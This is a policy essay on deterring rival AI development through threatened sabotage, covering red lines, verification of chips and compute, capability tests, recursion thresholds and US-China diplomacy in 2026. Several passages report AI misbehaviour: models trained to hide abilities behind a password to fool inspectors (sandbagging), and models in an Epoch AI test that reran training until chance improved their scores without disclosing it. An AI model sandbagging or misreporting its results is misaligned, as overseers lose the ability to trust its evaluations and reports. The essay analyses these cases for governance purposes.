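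Even a recursion may have no sharp beginning. Delaney calls it "quite fuzzy and continuous". Suppose AI systems do half of a developer's research one year, then 80 per cent, then 95 per cent. The definition covers only fully autonomous research, so the developer could use salami tactics, keeping a few people to approve each experiment and denying that it had crossed the line. If the threatening state moved the line back to 80 per cent to prevent this, it would have to explain why the danger began there rather than at 79.

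Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They add that if waiting for a recursion to begin proved too late, better transparency could help states commit to an earlier red line. A separate problem is whether anyone could monitor either line.

Communication is the most promising of the three tools, because it can correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. It would also have to continue for as long as the threat did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe frontier AI as a moving target, since better hardware and algorithms will eventually let developers advance without today's huge data centres. A red line based on data centre size would then miss some dangerous projects, and the two sides would have to agree on a new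 one.

Talks are difficult too, because a government can't easily ask whether a project is acceptable without revealing what the project is, and the government that answers has an incentive to sound stricter than it is. Successful talks reduce the ambiguity, so in practice Hendrycks and Khoja treat clearer lines as the goal.

### Whether sabotage can carry a message

If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild escalation to show the rival where the line is. Delaney similarly argues that China would probably begin with limited sabotage rather than a missile strike, which would give the United States time to negotiate. For such a warning to work, the rival has to notice that something has gone wrong, realise it was deliberate, connect it to a particular activity, and believe that stopping the activity will end the sabotage.

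The rival may notice a fault without realising that sabotage caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some forms of sabotage would leave few signs, which helps a saboteur avoid retaliation but makes it harder to send a message. In Fearon's discussion of hacked military systems, the victim does not know whether a failure is an enemy's work or its own mistake, and the same could happen in an AI project. Suppose a project has a serious fault in 20 per cent of months without any interference, and that sabotage would certainly cause one. Its managers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign state will sabotage it this month. If a fault occurs, they should put the chance of sabotage at only 36 per cent. If their initial estimate had been 50 per cent, they should now put it at 83 per cent.

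Covert sabotage therefore works best as a signal when the rival already expects it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue of MAIM as a whole that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". This makes early sabotage less useful as a fallback, because a rival that has not understood earlier warnings is the most likely to mistake sabotage for bad luck.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, shows how secrecy can prevent sabotage from serving as a warning. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind it and had wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves for the failures. As long as the engineers did so, the sabotage could slow the programme, but Iran could not learn from it which activities would bring more damage. Iran continued to enrich uranium after it discovered the worm.

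The risk of anonymous sabotage can deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but only if the rival thinks the risk depends on its own actions. A commuter whose car disappears from a car park, with no warning sign or towing receipt, will probably assume it was stolen and may buy a better lock. An AI developer hit by unexplained sabotage could similarly improve its security and continue the same research.

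A government under attack would also want to know who was responsible before responding. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the source emerged as a key need. If officials could not tell a Chinese warning from a Russian attack or an AI that had escaped control, they might retaliate against the wrong country or prepare for a wider war.

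The saboteur could solve part of this problem by privately admitting the sabotage to the rival's leaders, naming the research it objected to and promising to stop if the research stopped. The public would not know, so the leaders would be under less pressure to retaliate. But the rival would then learn where the line was from the message rather than the sabotage, and the saboteur could have sent the message first. The sabotage would mainly show that the threat was serious. The case for early escalation is stronger when it is meant to add credibility to a line that the rival already understands.

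An open attack would be much harder to misread, but it would put the rival's government under greater pressure to respond. The mildest steps on the escalation ladder are the least likely to start a war, but if they are covert, the rival is also least likely to understand their purpose.

### Why a rival might race anyway

Rehman and colleagues raise another objection that applies even if everyone knows where the line is. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up because of a threat or continues and suffers sabotage, so it may decide that it might as well continue.

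Let V be the value of success to the racing state, K the additional loss if its project is sabotaged, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Continuing is better than giving up if (1 − s)V > sK, which means s < V/(V + K). If V is 100 and K is 10, the state should continue unless sabotage has more than a 91 per cent chance of success. If the state making the threat can also impose a punishment of 90, K rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Sabotage that only destroys the project is a form of denial, and it has to be very reliable to deter a state that values success this highly.

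Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The racing state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods if the threats focused on a recursion. If it ignored milder steps and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue at all costs if it expected such a response. These are reasons to expect some delay, but a state that learns its rival has hostile intentions must still decide whether to risk a war.

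Formal work on AI races gives some support for penalties on the racer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who must decide when to deploy a powerful AI that might cause a disaster for both. Suppose deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which gives each player a payoff of −100, and the first to deploy gains 10 if all goes well. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of −12 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100), while letting the other player deploy first has an expected payoff of −20. Each player therefore prefers to go first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

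A worse disaster doesn't change this choice. If each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, going first is worth −192 and coming second is worth −200, so going first is still better by 8. The loss cancels out because both players bear it whoever deploys. In this example, a penalty of more than 8 that fell only on the first to deploy would make waiting the better choice. Tan has legal liability in mind, but targeted sabotage would also mainly penalize the player who races. On this reasoning, threatening a particular project could deter it when warning of a danger to everyone would not.

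The result assumes that the other player will deploy if the first one waits. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race at all and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. States can therefore rely on their shared fear of disaster to uphold a red line that takes effect before either has committed to racing, but a line set close to deployment needs a penalty for whoever crosses it.

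Other formal work is less encouraging about sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Root's result is consistent with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that states may turn to sabotage by default, but in the model sabotage is a harmful result of failing to cooperate. Adding the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

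Delaney has estimated the probability of the forecast, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and, if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgments, and Delaney notes that China's willingness to act depends partly on how it expects Washington to respond. On these estimates, MAIM seems a serious possibility, but too uncertain for a government to treat as the default.

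### Strategies that reject the threat

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr considers protection against attacks and accidents the most important part. Countries would disperse, conceal and defend their AI facilities, strengthen their infrastructure and prepare to keep working through disruptions.

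Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each side felt relatively safe because it could retaliate after a first strike, so the other had little to gain by striking. Under MAIM, each side's AI projects stay exposed to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja value this exposure because it lets each state check and restrain the other. They would treat a rival as hostile if it shielded its projects and refused to talk, whereas Mazarr would encourage both sides to shield theirs.

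Under either approach, a state may struggle to tell whether its rival is about to pull far ahead. Mazarr wants the United States to hide parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both would find it harder to judge the other's progress. Mazarr's strategy is safest if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects, because a state could then fall behind in one area without losing everything. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this assessment.

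A promise of restraint is also hard to believe when the state making it may later become far stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two problems with a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial compared with what a dominant state could gain by breaking the promise. The country's intentions may also change if it elects new leaders or if its existing leaders become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

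Patell and Guest still think that partial reassurance could prevent an attack if a rival is uncertain about the danger. Suppose China puts the chance that AI could bring dominance at 50 per cent, the chance that the United States would get there first at 60 per cent, and the chance that it would then try to destroy the Chinese state at 50 per cent. The chance of all three is 15 per cent. If American assurances reduced the last figure to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 9 per cent. The state in the earlier example acted only when it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of being dominated, so by that standard China would not attack.

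In April 2026 RAND published a second strategy that involves no threats against a rival's research. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down. Under this strategy, Washington would not have to decide which Chinese project has gone too far, but other policies would have to address MAIM's third danger, that someone loses control of a superintelligence.

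Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States would protect its projects, commit in advance to massive retaliation against sabotage and deliberately obscure its progress. A rival would find it harder to choose what to strike and when. The rival might also assume the worst, as a state facing an uninspected weapons programme can. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and the escalation ladder.

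A government that adopts any of these alternatives doesn't need to define how much AI research is too much, but it still has to discourage attacks on its own projects. Mueller describes three ways to do this: making attacks likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive through reassurance and shared benefits. Threatening to retaliate also requires a threshold for which attacks would trigger a response. A missile strike on a data centre would clearly cross it, but Mueller warns that threats are hardest to make credible against limited or deniable attacks. A government relying on Mazarr's or Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could leave its response to such attacks unclear, because its protection would not depend entirely on the attacker believing the threat.

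## Which AI thresholds could be stated and checked

A government that threatens a rival's AI research has to say which research it means. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gave three conditions for such a red line. The rival must be unable to do what the threatener fears without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

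These conditions rule out three of the weaknesses Altman found in red lines: gaps that let a rival go around them, crossings that nobody can verify, and imprecise wording. They still allow a line to forbid any amount of harmless activity. A ban on all computers, for example, would meet all three conditions, but no government would risk a war to enforce it.

A state could draw the line at any of several points in the development of an AI system. A developer needs chips and data centres, uses them to train a model, tests what the model can do, and may eventually let AI systems take over the research.

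| Threshold | What to measure | Who could measure it | How a rival could evade it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and large data centres | Chips made and sold; size and power use of sites | Intelligence agencies, chip makers, customs officials | Smuggling, stockpiles, many small sites | Probably years |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Better algorithms, unreported runs | Probably months |
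| Tested dangerous capabilities | Results of tests in areas such as hacking and virology | Developers and independent evaluators | Withholding a model, or training it to fail | Little, unless the line is well below the dangerous level |
| Intelligence recursion | How much research AI does without people | People inside the project | Keeping a few people to approve the work | Disputed, from days to years |

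### Chips and data centres

Abecassis favours drawing the line early, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are hard to hide. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A new chip factory takes years to build. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

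Individual chips are much easier to hide and hard for outsiders to count accurately. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification as one way to keep track of chips. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in mainland China. The reply doesn't show what the chip is computing.

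In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress towards superintelligence. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. They might also miss a new algorithm or model design that made large stockpiles unnecessary. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. He wants intelligence agencies to track talent, energy, algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, most of which satellites can't detect.

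Suppose a rival has 20 large data centres and is using one of them for a dangerous project. If monitoring by satellite images and power use flags 90 per cent of dangerous sites and 20 per cent of harmless ones, it will flag an average of 0.9 dangerous sites and 3.8 harmless ones, so a flagged site has only a 19 per cent chance of being dangerous. A state that strikes whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of danger, as in the earlier example, would usually hit a harmless site. If inspectors inside the buildings could cut false alarms to 2 per cent of harmless sites, a flagged site's chance of being dangerous would rise to 70 per cent.

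A line at this stage also forbids a great deal of harmless work. Abecassis accepts this because he wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, rather than permit most of it and deter only the dangerous part. But the United States and China have already built very large data centres, so a strict limit would require them to shut some down. That is compellence rather than deterrence, and it is usually harder to achieve. Because TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, a threat to sabotage chip production could also affect a third party.

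### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and some domestic laws already set thresholds for it. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. Governments can state such a limit exactly, and engineers in both countries would understand it the same way.

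Checking the limit is harder, since a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, compare their fingerprints with the records, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. If a secret run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspectors who sampled 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been used in the run. This works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, so a compute limit also depends on tracking chip production.

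In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. Arnold similarly objects that the AI-assisted verification Hendrycks and colleagues hope for might not exist until a project has already passed the critical thresholds.

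A limit on training compute weakens over time, even if inspectors can check it perfectly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that kept to the limit could, after two years, build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or give it more compute when it runs. The side making the threat would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time its rival might suspect it of doing so for its own advantage.

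Abecassis and three colleagues at MIRI allowed for this in a draft treaty in November 2025 by setting a very low limit. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small unregistered group could do little harm. This leaves a wide margin of safety, but it would also forbid training runs as large as those behind models that millions of people already use. OpenAI probably used about twenty times the permitted compute to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

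### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A threshold based on what a model can do would affect fewer harmless projects. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Companies already test for such abilities, and OpenAI has said it would halt development of a model with a critical level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards.

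A foreign government can run its own tests on any model a rival has released. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish models that anyone can download, which makes some of their progress visible. But the most dangerous model is likely to be one that nobody outside the project has used, and the government would need the developer's cooperation or a stolen copy to test it.

A developer that cooperated with inspectors could still hide what its model can do. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user entered a password, and a developer could give inspectors such a model without the password. Inspectors could guard against this by examining the model's internal workings or training it further themselves, but this would require the developer to trust them with its most valuable secrets.

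Abecassis points out that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, so they may discover that they have crossed a line only when they test the finished model. More training or better tools can then improve its abilities further. Different abilities also tend to improve together. A model trained to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research, so a state that forbids one ability may end up restricting general progress.

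Outsiders are unlikely to forecast these jumps any better. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of protein shape prediction. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, it would not have reached the level DeepMind's AlphaFold system achieved in 2020 until the 2070s. A state that relies on capability tests therefore needs to set its threshold well below the level it fears. The lower threshold would give it more warning, but would make it harder to persuade the rival that crossing it justified sabotage.

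### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues' main red line, fully autonomous AI research, comes later than the other thresholds. Abecassis objects that developers will approach it gradually and that rivals will have little time to respond once someone has crossed it. Both objections could hold, since progress could be gradual until the last human researcher became unnecessary and very fast afterwards.

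Progress so far has been rapid, with no obvious place to draw a line. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) summarises estimates by the research group METR of the length of task AI can complete with 50 per cent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. Another research group, Epoch AI, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. A project could score 5 on fifty tasks and 3 on the rest, and the two sides would have to decide whether that counted as a recursion.

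Current systems fall well short of full automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran on two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for the extra time its method took, Sol's gain was 15 per cent of the human method's, and it apparently came from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar result. The agents did the engineering for unpublished research projects without help, but their research did not satisfy the people who had written the original papers.

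Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models do much better than models from a year earlier would have. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had not reached DeepMind's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. On this evidence, no publicly known model had crossed the recursion line by autumn 2026.

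The Epoch AI test also shows how hard the line would be to monitor. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this, so people had to check all the results. The test went out of date within months because newer models had probably seen the paper during training and no longer had to invent the method. They came closer to the human result but still fell short. Inspectors would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries and access to the developer's newest model.

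Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, but whether that leaves enough warning depends on how quickly a rival can act. For example, a rival might need two months to notice a recursion and one month each to confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out. Those five months would leave seven to spare if the recursion took a year, but the response would come two months too late if it took three months. Sabotage may also fail to end the project. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but he had yet to see a game in which this stopped AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited.

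Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, an earlier red line backed by better transparency, relies on inspections that no rival has yet agreed to.

### Whether threats can win inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they would not have to rely on spying alone. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know which projects to threaten.

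He sees one solution, which is to threaten targets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside the AI industry. A state can find a power station without inspectors. However, he calls this strategy apparently unprecedented and points out that states have good reason to resist blackmail. States might also mislead inspectors.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not address the circularity directly, but they describe a gradual move from states' own spying and sabotage to shared verification. The circularity is less of a problem if the early information only has to identify a suspicious site. The threatener could then make the refusal of an inspection its red line. That would meet the conditions for monitoring and communication very well, because both sides would know whether the inspectors had got in.

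Iraq shows the danger of this approach. After the Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to admit weapons inspectors, and in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with them. The United States and Britain bombed the country for four days that December. The inspectors, who had left just before the attack, did not return for almost four years. As later happened in Iran, the inspectors lost their access because the threat was carried out. By 2003 the American and British governments were so uncertain about Iraq's weapons that they went to war over stockpiles that did not exist.

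States have also obtained inspections by trading concessions, without first using force. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors visit its bases. Fear of the missiles helped to bring both sides to the talks, which gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence can lead to cooperation. But the inspectors were counting missiles, which they could recognise by sight.

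Access also creates a risk of theft. Arnold warns that watching a rival's progress can be hard to distinguish from stealing the secrets needed to catch up. A state that suspected theft would have good reason to shut the inspectors out. This risk is smallest for chips and power use, which inspectors can check without seeing a model, and greatest for a recursion, which they could confirm only by learning how the research was done.

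### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched a broader campaign for limits set by treaty, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Hendrycks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

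The campaign uses "red line" to mean an international prohibition rather than a threat by one state against another. National governments would write the prohibitions into law and punish violators at home, so a company that crossed a line would face a regulator rather than sabotage by a foreign state. A court could settle some doubts about the wording, and an international body modelled on the IAEA could check compliance.

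The Call did not specify the red lines. The organisers list examples but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as a ban on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as a ban on systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This second ban comes close to prohibiting a recursion, but it doesn't define a significant improvement, and a company could arguably comply by having a manager approve the project in advance.

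Chinese and Western scientists had already closed part of that gap in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which they produced in Beijing in 2024 as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement's version required human assistance as well as approval, so a manager's signature would not be enough. It also proposed a red line against systems that could consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines, which protects the monitoring that those lines depend on.

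IDAIS wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under MAIM, the threatening state has to find evidence of danger. Putting the burden of proof on developers would make it less important for outsiders to detect every violation. But developers can't yet prove much about how a powerful model will behave, so enforcing this rule strictly would stop a lot of research.

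The organisers of the Call had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define a clearer set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, they wanted either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching treaty talks. After six workshops, they reported that participants kept naming the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is much easier to agree on areas of risk than on thresholds.

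Governments had not agreed on such red lines by early December 2026, although the idea had gained support. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They named no thresholds, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. That mild response makes a threshold easier to accept. The meeting could also work like the harmless warning in the earlier model, giving a developer the chance to stop before anyone punishes it. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI,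 according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Companies joined governments in a further declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a shared public collection of testing methods. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use, but the declaration doesn't specify what would require a shutdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the declaration included no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thought it lacked effective enforcement. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

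Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems. A framework delivered on his timetable would arrive almost a year after the Call's deadline, and governments would still have to decide which test results were unacceptable.

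## What the United States and China have said about AI red lines

Neither the United States nor China has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects or named a level of AI research it would not tolerate. Neither has said how it would respond if someone stole or sabotaged its own AI. But both governments made many statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, and some sounded like the start of a red line.

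A government may be vague on purpose, or because it has not made up its mind, or because it could not get the other side to agree to anything clearer. When officials are vague on purpose, they tend to repeat one formula and refuse to explain it, as US officials do over Taiwan. When they have not settled a policy, they improvise, so the wording changes from one speaker to the next. If two governments have agreed on a vague principle, they should be able to publish the same words.

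The United States acts against Chinese AI development mainly by limiting which chips China can buy. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip available to China under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had also moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. These limits are fairly precise, but they are a form of denial and don't depend on what Chinese developers do with the chips they have. To turn them into a deterrent threat, Washington would have to say which Chinese projects would bring tighter limits. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using the limits more as leverage in negotiations. They argue that China will not accept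 a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

President Trump has shown little interest in defining a limit. In September he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and said he worried about losing America's edge over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that nine days later he told the United Nations he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. American silence on red lines may well be deliberate. American developers are ahead, so they would probably be the first to cross any red line based on what AI can do, and Beijing could then cite Washington's own definition against it.

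### A proposed strategy against theft and sabotage

Washington has more reason to speak clearly about attacks on American AI. The most detailed proposal for doing so is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations. They interviewed experts from industry, government and civil society, then asked 14 people at a workshop to score possible priorities. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging American AI ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also took account of how hard each task would be. The scores show that this small group wanted a strategy, but the strategy's design came from the specialists who wrote that part of the paper.

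In October 2024 the US government called protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", but did not say how it would respond to theft. Gekker and colleagues think adversaries may reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing it is acceptable. They add that if the government decides how to respond only after an attack, it will face the harms of escalation without having had the deterrent benefit of a warning.

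They recommend a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials, and a short public statement based on it that is deliberately less specific. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough chips run the model. The classified policy might direct the Treasury to prepare sanctions against companies that use the stolen model, and specify which diplomats the State Department should expel. The public statement might say only that the United States will impose serious costs on any state that steals its most advanced models.

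Officials need the detail because theft, sabotage, attacks on suppliers and the coercion of staff may call for different responses, and at least half a dozen departments and agencies would be involved. Someone also has to check in advance that each response is legal. A shared policy could prevent confusion like that of 1991, when President Bush ruled out nuclear retaliation against Iraq but apparently never told the Pentagon. It could also help answer Sagan's objection that a large government cannot keep its officials' threats consistently vague, because they would all work from the same text. But a document that many agencies use is more likely to leak. If the secret policy turned out to be milder than the public one, the leak would weaken the threat, much as Bush's memoir did.

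The main reason to keep the public statement short is flexibility. A rigid promise could force the government into a response that did not fit the attack or that led to further escalation. An attack may not match any category officials anticipated, and the culprit may dispute the evidence. Secrecy about responses also protects intelligence sources.

Gekker and colleagues want the public statement to be clear about red lines. They write that "clearly signaling red lines can shape how adversaries behave", while keeping the possible responses undisclosed leaves the government room to choose. Tertrais considered this combination of a clear line and an unspecified response one of two reasonable options. Elsewhere, though, Gekker and colleagues call for credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. Washington could do both by promising sanctions as a minimum and leaving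 open whether it would go further.

### Naming the assets and their owners

An explicit red line has to specify what it protects, and Gekker and colleagues warn that naming AI assets as strategic could reveal to adversaries that they are valuable and vulnerable. Suppose 100 companies supply the AI industry, 10 of them hold something worth stealing, and a foreign agency can break into 10 companies a year. If the agency chooses at random, it will hit one valuable company a year on average. If Washington publishes a list of the 10, the agency can hit all of them. The threat that comes with the list would have to prevent 90 per cent of those break-ins just to bring the number back to one.

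The warning matters much less for famous companies, because foreign spies already know without a list that OpenAI and Anthropic have valuable models. It matters most for obscure suppliers, such as a firm that makes one essential part of a data centre's security system. The government could avoid the problem by describing the forbidden act, such as stealing a leading model's weights, without saying where the weights are. But it would then have to decide after a theft whether the model had been important enough, leaving some vagueness.

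Unlike missile bases, the leading American models belong to private companies, and Gekker and colleagues find no clear government commitment to protect them. A rival may doubt that a president would risk a serious confrontation over a company's stolen property. The government also depends on the company to discover and report the theft, and a company with investors to reassure or business abroad may be reluctant to report it. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the strategy to set out what companies must do as well as how the government would help them. Otherwise, a company might spend less on security because it expected the government's threats to protect it.

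Even after a prompt report, the government has to say who was responsible. Gekker and colleagues think American agencies can usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this in public. They want officials to decide beforehand how to act when the accused state denies involvement. A threat of punishment also cannot undo a theft, because the thief can keep a copy. Several of the paper's other priorities, such as tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, therefore rely on denial, which means making theft harder to carry out.

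The lack of a public American threat seems to reflect the absence of a policy more than a decision to stay silent. According to Gekker and colleagues, no office is in charge of extending American deterrence to attacks on AI. A classified policy could exist, but it would probably leave traces. The government would have to put an official in charge of it and tell companies what to report. After the next serious theft, officials from different departments would also describe the theft in similar terms. If they contradicted one another for a week, that would suggest they had no shared written policy.

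### The September dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House soon afterwards. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes what each government published about that meeting.

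China said the two countries could continue to discuss AI, "exchange views on its risks and benefits" and jointly prevent its misuse. It added that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The two accounts are compatible, but the United States described more formal arrangements and called the technology "super intelligence" rather than AI.

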